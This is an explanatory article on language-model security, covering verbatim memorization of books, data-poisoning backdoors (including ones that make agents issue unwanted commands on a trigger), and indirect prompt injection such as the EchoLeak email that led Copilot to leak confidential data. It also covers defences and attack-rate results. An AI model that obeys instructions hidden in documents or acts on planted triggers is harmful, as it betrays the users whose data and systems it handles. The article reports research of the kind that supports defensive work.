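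For a language model, the closest equivalent of a one-off label is a fact that the training text states once. A model that doesn't store such facts has to guess or abstain when someone asks about them. But a model can store a fact without storing the sentence that states it, and Feldman's proof doesn't show that it must store the exact wording. The novels also differ from his rare examples because they are probably among the most repeated texts in the training data. His argument gives a good reason to expect accurate models to retain some private details that appeared once in training, but a much weaker reason to accept that they will recite bestsellers. Exact recall of common texts has other uses, such as quoting a poem or a software licence correctly for a user.

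### Proof of extraction

A capable model can sometimes produce a sentence from a book without having memorized it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of extraction therefore needs a comparison with similar text that the model can't have seen. They compared 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in OLMo 2 32B's training data with 5,000 from articles dated after the data ended.

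When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it completed 7.54 per cent of the passages from training and 1.84 per cent of unseen passages, so a researcher who tested only training text would have overstated memorization. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. The 0.04 per cent came from a single supposedly unseen passage, which turned out to match text in the training data.

The team turned this comparison into a statistical test. It calculates the probability that the model will produce a given passage, does the same for N unseen passages, and computes

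p = (1 + number of unseen passages with at least as high a probability) / (N + 1)

If p is below 1 per cent, for instance, the researcher can claim that the model has memorized the passage, with at most a 1 per cent chance of wrongly making that claim about a comparable passage it has not seen. If the model is simply told to repeat a sentence in the prompt, p stays high, because the model will repeat unseen sentences just as readily.

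To test whole books for memorization, the researchers compared each one with a later book by the same author. They compared *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, after removing the later novel's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe. The highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any 50 tokens of a later book was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. Any passage of that length in the older book with a higher probability counted as memorized. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

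Most of this text would never appear in an answer. The number of attempts needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a passage at least once is about 3 divided by the probability of producing it in one attempt. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, that is 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take several times the age of the universe at a thousand a second. Within a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts, users could obtain only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose limiting the term "extractable memorization" to text that passes the comparison and that a user could obtain in a realistic number of attempts.

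The difference between storing a text and reproducing it matters in court. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in GEMA v. OpenAI, a case over nine German songs, that both memorizing lyrics in a model and reproducing them in its answers infringe copyright (RTÉ, *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*). Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

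Lawyers and researchers also disagree about what counts as a match. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper that prospective plaintiffs want to cite, reports that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book. A. Feder Cooper, who led the studies of open models, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that this figure doesn't measure how much memorized text fine-tuning reveals. It counts any run of five matching words, and it pools matches from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. The models also worked from detailed summaries that could give away some of the wording, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports no comparison with books the models hadn't seen. Cooper accepts that some of the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine, and thinks it very plausible that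 fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of memorized text.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that Morris's team dismisses extraction too readily. They argue that the training data may have contained near-copies of passages the team treated as unseen, which would make memorization look like generalization. They add that failing to find memorization with one method doesn't show that another method would also fail.

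### What the remedies cost

Deduplication removes repeated text before training, and repetition is the best-established cause of memorization. Deduplication probably reduces a model's abilities only slightly in most cases, since Carlini and colleagues note that the repeated text models memorize most easily is often of low quality. But developers also repeat some text on purpose, as Ai2 did with the best web pages in Olmo 3's training data.

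Deduplication also does not remove all memorization. Carlini's team found that models sometimes reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in the training data. The Pythia models, open models that researchers often use for such studies, have versions trained on deduplicated text, and *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) could still use 20,000 memorized sequences for each model it tested. A program that looks for duplicate documents may miss a novel that remains in the data as thousands of separate quotations.

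Developers can instead filter out particular works before training. This is more reliable if they also find quotations from those works in other texts, but the model misses whatever else it would have learned from the filtered text. According to Ahmed and colleagues, AI companies defending against copyright claims argue that they need copyrighted material to produce competitive models. The companies have an interest in saying so, and they could measure how much leaving out a given set of books weakens a model.

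Filters on a model's answers don't change its parameters, so they avoid this loss but leave the stored text in place. The recovery of *1984* and the Harry Potter novel from Claude shows that such safeguards can fail. Carlini's team suggested limiting the length of prompts, since long prompts bring out more memorized text. That would make models less useful today, when many people use them to read long documents.

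Differential privacy instead guarantees mathematically that adding or removing any one training example makes little difference to the trained model. In its simplest form, adding or removing one example can make any outcome of training at most e^ε times as likely, where ε is a number the developer chooses. Smaller values of ε give more protection.

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from a single example, such as a birthday that appears once in the training text. Without that example, the model has a 1/365 chance of giving the right date. With ε = 1, the example can raise this chance to at most e/365, or 0.7 per cent. The birthday stays private because the model practically never learns it.

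The accuracy lost to private training varies by task. Feldman cites experiments from 2017 in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2 to 98 per cent on handwritten digits, but from 92.8 to 82.7 per cent on photographs of house numbers. His theory predicts that the losses will be greatest for rare groups, since the classifier has the fewest examples of them to learn from. These were small image classifiers, so the figures don't apply to language models. But Carlini and colleagues also described private training in 2022 as slow, computationally demanding, and generally harmful to a model's usefulness.

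The guarantee weakens quickly when text recurs. If a birthday appears in k separate examples, the limit on its probability rises to e^(kε)/365. With ε = 1, the limit is 41 per cent for five copies and exceeds 100 per cent for six, at which point it no longer rules anything out. Differential privacy is therefore much better at stopping a model from learning rare facts than at stopping it from reciting a famous novel.

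## Backdoors planted with 250 documents

Anyone can publish text on the web, and developers collect too much of it to read. Their training data may therefore include text written to change how a model behaves. Researchers call adding such text data poisoning. One aim of poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests don't include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them.

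Earlier experiments on pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share is 260 million tokens, which few attackers could supply. On this assumption, poisoning gets harder as models grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

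### Seventy-two poisoned models

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to train the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

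To detect gibberish, the team measured the perplexity of what each model wrote after 300 test excerpts, with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If the attack's success had depended on this share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest.

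Souly and colleagues also tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia 6.9B from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and varied the share of planted text from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. The model needed somewhat more examples when many fell into the same batch, the set of texts used for one update of the parameters. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

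Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on datasets that ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with planted examples that made it drop its refusals when the trigger was present. This formula fits the results closely:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the total number of examples and k is the number of planted ones. The formula requires about 30 planted examples among 1,000, and about 34 among 100,000, for a success rate of 80 per cent. The team warns that other formulas could fit equally well, but any good fit would have to depend on n just as weakly.

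However, the number needed can vary with the training settings. When the team taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, they needed between 50 and 90 examples to pass 80 per cent at all three dataset sizes. The learning rate controls the size of each parameter update, and when the team raised it sixteenfold in a separate test with 1,000 examples, the number needed fell from 90 to 20.

Backdoors also fade with further training on clean text. In the Pythia models that Souly and colleagues had poisoned, the success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples. In the Llama experiments, a backdoor learned at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

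### Learning from few examples

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects roughly cancel out. A larger model trains on more clean text, which could dilute the planted documents, but it also needs fewer examples to learn something. This second property, called sample efficiency, is a large part of what makes big models useful, because it lets them learn a fact or a programming convention that the training text mentions only a few times. If the explanation is right, sample efficiency also lets them learn a planted pattern.

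This is a hypothesis, and the experiments don't test it directly, because model size and the amount of text grew together in the main runs. The additional runs suggest that dilution has little effect for model size to cancel. At a fixed size, a model trained on four times as much clean text needed roughly the same number of planted documents. This makes sense if ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, because then training on more of it does little to change what the model has learned to produce after the trigger.

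There is good evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that they memorize a text after fewer exposures to it. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a model with 2.8 billion parameters memorized longer sequences after 20 exposures than one with 160 million did after 40.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. When a small model sees a rare pattern, it learns a little of it, but updates for common patterns overwrite this before the rare one appears again. A larger model has spare parameters. Once it has learned the common patterns well, they cause only weak updates, so what it learned of the rare pattern survives and the model can build on it the next time the pattern appears.

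To test this, Huang and colleagues inserted artificial tasks into the pretraining text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task was to compare pairs of tokens according to a hidden order. When examples of the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. The team then kept the total number of examples constant but delivered them in clumps. Models learned less when the gaps between clumps were longer, as expected if they forget during the gaps. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often pointed along the direction that mattered for the task (average cosine similarity 0.10). In a 1-billion-parameter model the average was nearly zero, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what the model had learned.

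These tasks were harmless and had no triggers, so the experiment supports the proposed cause but does not show that it operates in backdoors. Studies of poisoned fine-tuning provide more direct evidence. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, at most 2 per cent of them harmful. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, though the trend was probably reversed in the Gemma 2 family. The team calls its evidence on backdoors specifically suggestive but inconclusive.

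An earlier study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), planted 100 examples that made models misjudge whether a text was favourable. A 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these mistakes as a 770-million-parameter one. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least affected in the study's second experiment, which aimed to make models useless on other tasks.

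Independent evidence also suggests that the absolute amount of planted text matters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, with no trigger, in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When planted text made up 0.001 per cent of the tokens, it shifted the smallest model's preferences by 3.0 percentage points and the largest model's by 11.2. The largest model had trained on 20 times as much text, and therefore on 20 times as much planted text, and most of the difference disappears when the models are compared at similar amounts. About 260,000 planted tokens shifted the smallest model by 9.5 points, and 520,000 shifted the largest by 11.2. With 2.6 million planted tokens for the smallest model and 5.2 million for the largest, the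 shifts were 18.6 and 18.7 points.

The poisoned share of the training text matters when the poison is random corruption, which makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that the relative increase in perplexity follows a power law, C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. The share probably matters because the corrupted text competes with clean text on the same predictions. A backdoor avoids this competition by using a trigger that clean text lacks.

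### An unwanted command that survives post-training

A backdoor that produces gibberish is only a nuisance, and Souly and colleagues did not put their main models through realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent issue an unwanted command when a trigger appeared. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 per cent of which was planted text. They then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. This post-training included supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, all on clean data.

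The team tried about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, 32 times each. These are the results in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

| Parameters | Requests with at least one success in 32 tries | Range over the three runs | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.5–30.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 24.4–83.5 | 10.9 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 87.9–96.7 | 50.9 |

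Hu and colleagues argue that 32 tries is a fair test because an agent in wide use may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. Counting any success in 32 tries also makes the attack look stronger than the per-try rate does. The ranges for the two smaller models overlap, but the rise with size is clear at 4 billion parameters. A second trigger was much weaker, but its rates also rose with size, from 2.1 to 4.0 to 10.5 per cent.

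Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model, the attack's success rate within 32 tries rose from 30.2 per cent after pretraining to 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and hardly changed after that. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the test's conversation format, which the model learned only during fine-tuning. Models without planted data never issued the command, and the poisoned agents almost never did so without the trigger. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3, so a developer who tested only ability would not have noticed the backdoor.

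Souly's team found that model size made almost no difference, which seems to conflict with Hu's result. But Hu's team gave every model the same amount of planted and clean text, so their experiment shows the effect of size more directly. They also measured whether a behaviour persists through post-training, and they suspect that larger models retain a rare association better through that stage. Souly's team chose a behaviour so easy to learn that 250 documents were enough for every model. They tested only three quantities, so they could have missed moderate differences in how many documents each size needed. Anthropic took part in the study, and the graphs published with its summary hint at such a difference. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models started to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 planted documents, and the 600-million-parameter model after about 150 to 250.

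The agent backdoor needed far more planted text to work well. In one run, Hu and colleagues reduced the planted share for the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the 420,000 tokens that had reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study, but the attack succeeded on only 1.4 per cent of requests, even with 32 tries. The run used the weaker trigger and was not repeated, and a run with 20 times as much planted text did slightly worse, at 0.8 per cent. The result shows that the backdoor can sometimes work at this level, but it is weak evidence of how often.

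Hu's team also planted 250 documents in models of all three sizes, and none of those backdoors worked after post-training. Their documents were about 200 tokens long, compared with 1,680 in the earlier study, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens. It is unclear whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more. The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour under one set of conditions, and other behaviours can require many more.

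### From the web to the training data

In both studies, the researchers put the documents straight into the training data. A real attacker would need the developer to collect the documents and not filter them out. Anthropic considers this the main obstacle, and argues that attackers were never much limited by the number of documents they could write.

Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of getting planted text into training data through comments on web pages. They simulated the insertions so that no real site was affected. In a sample of 181,857 pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the filters that Ai2 uses for Olmo 3's training data. The product of these figures is a 0.13 per cent chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. At that rate, getting 250 planted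 pages into the data would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which they think is feasible with automation.

The filters mostly rejected pages for reasons unrelated to poisoning, since pages with ordinary comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent. The attack would probably need many more pages than the estimate suggests, because the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them would supply only about 3 per cent of the tokens in Souly's 250 documents. Better-placed attackers might plant more text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

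An attack's success also depends on the kind of text planted. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. The attack that needed only 250 documents in the 2025 study planted gibberish, so it is one of the easiest to stop.

Later training can weaken the effect of planted text that does get into the training data. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) reproduced pretraining backdoors from earlier research in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. In the same run, they added benchmark questions and their answers to the training text. Repeating an answer four times raised the model's score on those questions by only about 1 percentage point, while repeating it 144 times raised the score by 19 points, so the model had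 forgotten most of what it saw only four times. Their results also suggest that text seen late in training has more influence than text seen early.

The effect of model size on whether planted behaviour survives is less certain than Hu's results alone suggest. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the brand preferences that Graf's team had planted at 0.1 per cent fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The unwanted command showed the opposite pattern. One possible reason is that fine-tuning on ordinary questions changes how a model gives opinions in general, but never activates behaviour that needs a trigger. The models also differed in size and training, and no experiment has yet compared the two kinds of planted behaviour under the same conditions.

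The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are far larger. Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe in those models but could not test this. They also used a single fixed command, and it is not known whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to its circumstances, such as writing subtly insecure code.

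### Defences

The most obvious way to weaken backdoors would be to make models learn less from a few examples. In experiments, lowering the learning rate raised the number of planted examples that GPT-3.5 needed to learn a backdoor, and *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* suggests stopping training early. Both changes would probably also make the model worse at learning rare but useful things. Differential privacy has the same drawback and gives practically no guarantee against 250 examples that all teach the same thing.

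Filtering the data leaves the model's ability to learn intact. If an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents, a filter can sometimes stop it without removing them all. Removing 60 per cent of 250 documents leaves 100, which were too few in Souly's experiments. But if the attacker planted 10,000, the filter would have to remove 99 per cent to leave 100.

Current filters can fall well short of even 60 per cent. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors on a fine-tuning set with 100 planted examples and 5,040 harmless ones. Most versions of the detectors found none of the planted examples, and the best missed most of them, because the examples looked like normal questions and answers. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for image-caption pairs, did much better, on average catching 98.4 per cent of the planted pairs and wrongly flagging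 5.4 per cent of the clean ones, though some attacks adapted to it still succeeded. Nobody has shown comparable results for pretraining text.

Developers can also look for backdoors in the finished model. Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger, some compare the parameters of clean and poisoned models, and some screen prompts for odd strings. Screening prompts causes false alarms because real prompts contain many odd strings. Anthropic argues that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to commit to the planted text first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model, though this only helps if the inspection works.

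A developer who knows what the hidden behaviour is can train against it with few examples. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 models that switched to German after a trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent, and in Pythia the same approach reduced it almost to zero. The method required knowing that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German, but not what the trigger was.

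For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking what the model does, since a hidden command can cause harm only if something executes it. The developer can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, have a separate program screen its commands, or require a person to approve risky ones. These measures make an agent slower and less convenient, but they work even if the developer doesn't know the trigger, and they don't remove anything the model has learned.

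## Hidden instructions in web pages and emails

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a firm's confidential data by emailing an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's emails and files to answer questions. The employee did not have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The email contained instructions for Copilot, phrased like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it retrieved the email along with internal documents and put them all in the prompt. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and copied confidential details into its answer, in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker.

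Microsoft had a filter for such instructions, but the email got past it. The company fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before it became public, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Real attackers have since tried similar methods. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, another security company, found phishing emails written to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant.

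Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish it from jailbreaking, in which someone tries to make a model break its safety rules. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection. Unlike a backdoor, an indirect injection doesn't require the attacker to plant anything in the training data. It relies only on the model's ability to learn from its prompt and follow instructions, two of the most useful abilities that training produces.

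### How models learn from the prompt

Picking up a task from examples in the prompt, as a base model does with a few-shot prompt, is called in-context learning. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a mechanism for it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). It relies on attention heads, the parts of a model that let the calculation at one token use information from earlier tokens. Suppose the prompt is "plum seven anchor plum" and each word is one token. The words are arbitrary, so general knowledge of English is little help in predicting the next one. Two heads in different layers can work it out together:

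1. In an early layer, one head gives each position information about the token before it. The position of "seven" now carries the information that "plum" came just before.
2. In a later layer, at the second "plum", an induction head looks for an earlier position that "plum" came just before. It finds "seven".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "seven" comes next.

The second head needs the output of the first, so a model with only one layer can't normally do this. Olsson's team examined 34 models and found that induction heads formed quite suddenly, early in training. To measure in-context learning, they compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 during the same short period. One-layer models showed no such change unless the team altered their design so that a single layer could do both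 steps.

The team also removed induction heads from small models, and in-context learning got much worse. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the two changes happened at the same time. Some heads in larger models matched words by meaning, such as a word with its translation, which might explain how a copying mechanism could help with translation. But *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that learning from a few examples depends mainly on other heads, which encode the task itself. Many of these started out as induction heads, so induction may be an early step towards the full ability.

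Sang Michael Xie and colleagues described the problem the model has to solve, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). Every document has some hidden property, such as its topic or format, and a model that works out this property predicts the rest of the document better. A prompt with examples gives the model evidence about which task it is looking at:

P(next text | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(next text | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

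Suppose one word list in 100 is English–French, and the pair "sea: mer" is 1,000 times as likely in such a list as in other lists. After this one pair, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the list is English–French. If "bread: pain" is equally strong evidence, the odds rise to about 10,000 to 1, and "maison" becomes by far the most likely continuation after "house:".

Xie's team trained small models on artificial documents, each with its own hidden property, and the models learned from examples in the prompt without being trained to do so. When all the documents shared one property, the ability did not appear. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Sewon Min and colleagues, 2022) provided further support. Giving the examples in a prompt random labels barely lowered accuracy on many tasks, which suggests that the examples mostly helped the model identify the task. But *Larger Language Models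 Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) showed that larger models can also learn reversed labels from a prompt. The prompt can therefore override what a model learned in training more easily when the model is larger.

Training text encourages in-context learning because it is bursty. A surname may be absent from thousands of documents and then occur twenty times in one article, where the best way to predict it is to look back. Stephanie Chan and colleagues tested this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), using sequences of handwritten characters with labels. In the bursty sequences, the character the model had to label had already appeared several times. Models trained on more of these sequences were better at learning the labels of new characters from the sequence alone, but they stored fewer of the familiar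 labels in their parameters. Models could both learn from the sequence and store labels when a few characters were very common and many were rare, as words are in natural language.

Pretraining therefore rewards a model for using anything in the prompt that helps to predict what comes next, whoever wrote it.

### From examples to plain requests

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3, a base model, to respond to plain requests that contained no examples. They fine-tuned it on answers written by about 40 contractors, trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of different answers, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. They called the result InstructGPT.

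The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent as much computation as pretraining, which suggests that they mostly taught the model to use abilities it already had. The contractors were judging how well the answers met typical requests, so their preference for the smaller model doesn't show that it knew as much as the larger one.

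InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96 per cent of its instruction data was in English. This generalization makes an assistant useful, because nobody could write a training example for every request. But it also means the model learned to follow instructions in general, not just certain requests from certain people. Ouyang's team reported that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When told to write something toxic, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

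### One stream of tokens

Copilot's model received Microsoft's instructions, the employee's question, internal documents and the attacker's email as a single sequence of tokens. Chat software puts special markers around the different parts, and it can keep these markers reliable by making sure that outside text never contains a genuine one. But the markers are tokens too, and only training determines how much they affect what the model does with the text they enclose.

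Databases once had a similar problem, known as SQL injection. A visitor could type a database command into a form on a website, and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation.

A model can't ignore documents, because it needs their contents to do its job. An assistant that summarizes an email has to report that the sender wants a reply by Friday, without treating this as an order to write one. Sometimes the user does want the model to follow instructions in a document, such as the installation steps on a software project's web page. The same sentence can be an instruction in one case and information in another, depending on what the user asked for.

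More capable models aren't necessarily better at ignoring hidden instructions. In one Inverse Scaling Prize task, models had to process sentences without obeying the instructions inside them, and larger models tended to do worse. Models also learn from examples in the prompt, so a long prompt full of harmful examples can shift their behaviour in that direction even without an explicit instruction.

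### Teaching models whom to obey

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, proposed training models to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from web pages and other tools comes last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, if a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, the chatbot should agree when a customer asks it to speak Spanish but refuse when the customer demands a car for one dollar.

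The team generated training examples with compatible instructions and with conflicting ones. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels. The model learned to answer the whole request. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The team treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting, which is safer but rules out cases like the installation page.

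Training GPT-3.5 this way improved its robustness by up to 63 per cent, depending on the type of attack. Robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30 per cent although the team had left them out of the training data, so what the model learned extended beyond the attacks it was trained on. The model also sometimes refused harmless requests that resembled attacks.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make the ranking easier to learn. The method adds a signal to each token's internal representation to show whether the token came from the developer, the user or outside data, whereas markers appear only at the edges of a passage. The signal improved robustness, but the model still has to learn to act on it.

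OpenAI's recent results suggest that ranking works much better against attacks typed into the chat than against instructions hidden in documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, the defence success rates in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) imply failure rates of about 0.01 per cent for direct attacks and 2.87 per cent for indirect ones. The gap probably exists because a model can often refuse a suspicious chat message outright, but has to keep using a document while ignoring part of it.

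### Attack rates in late 2026

Models have become much harder to fool in the past year. In late 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, then the most resistant of the leading models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. If all attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the last two figures would have been 38 and 99 per cent. The much lower figure at 100 attempts suggests that some attacks worked easily and others almost never did.

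Anthropic published more recent results in September 2026, in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. Gray Swan's current benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they had worked on several models. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker succeeded in 0.1 per cent of cases on the first attempt, 0.7 per cent within ten attempts and 1.0 per cent within 15. Within 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24 and 53 per cent for most others. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent can matter to an attacker who sends many emails, because a message that reaches 1,000 assistants would hijack one of them on average.

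These figures apply only to the attacks in the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. After Gray Swan's attacks changed, Anthropic reported 4.8 per cent for the same model.

Attackers who adapt to their target succeed far more often. Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker called Shade, which gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In 2026 Gray Swan built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. This table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting. The probes in the last column are programs that check documents and other tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

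| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 | 90.93 | 18.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 19.47 | 15.76 |

Opus 5 went from resisting 97 per cent of attempts to resisting 9 per cent, although neither the model nor the scenarios had changed. Anthropic regards the test as much harsher than real conditions, because the attacker practised on the same scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts may get them detected. The results are still a good reason not to treat a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks as proof of safety.

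The high figures for Fable 5.1 come from another safeguard, a filter that passes requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when it detects a possible cybersecurity risk. Every successful attack by the stronger version of Shade was on a request passed to Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, those were the requests the filter didn't flag, so the attacks in them may have been easier to resist.

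Other settings were safer. When models controlled a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the blog SuperAlign reports a success rate of 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts in such a setting, and 57.1 per cent with safeguards on. In web browsing, attacks hijacked Fable 5.1 in 10 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. But the browsing attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused, so they were a less severe test of the newer model.

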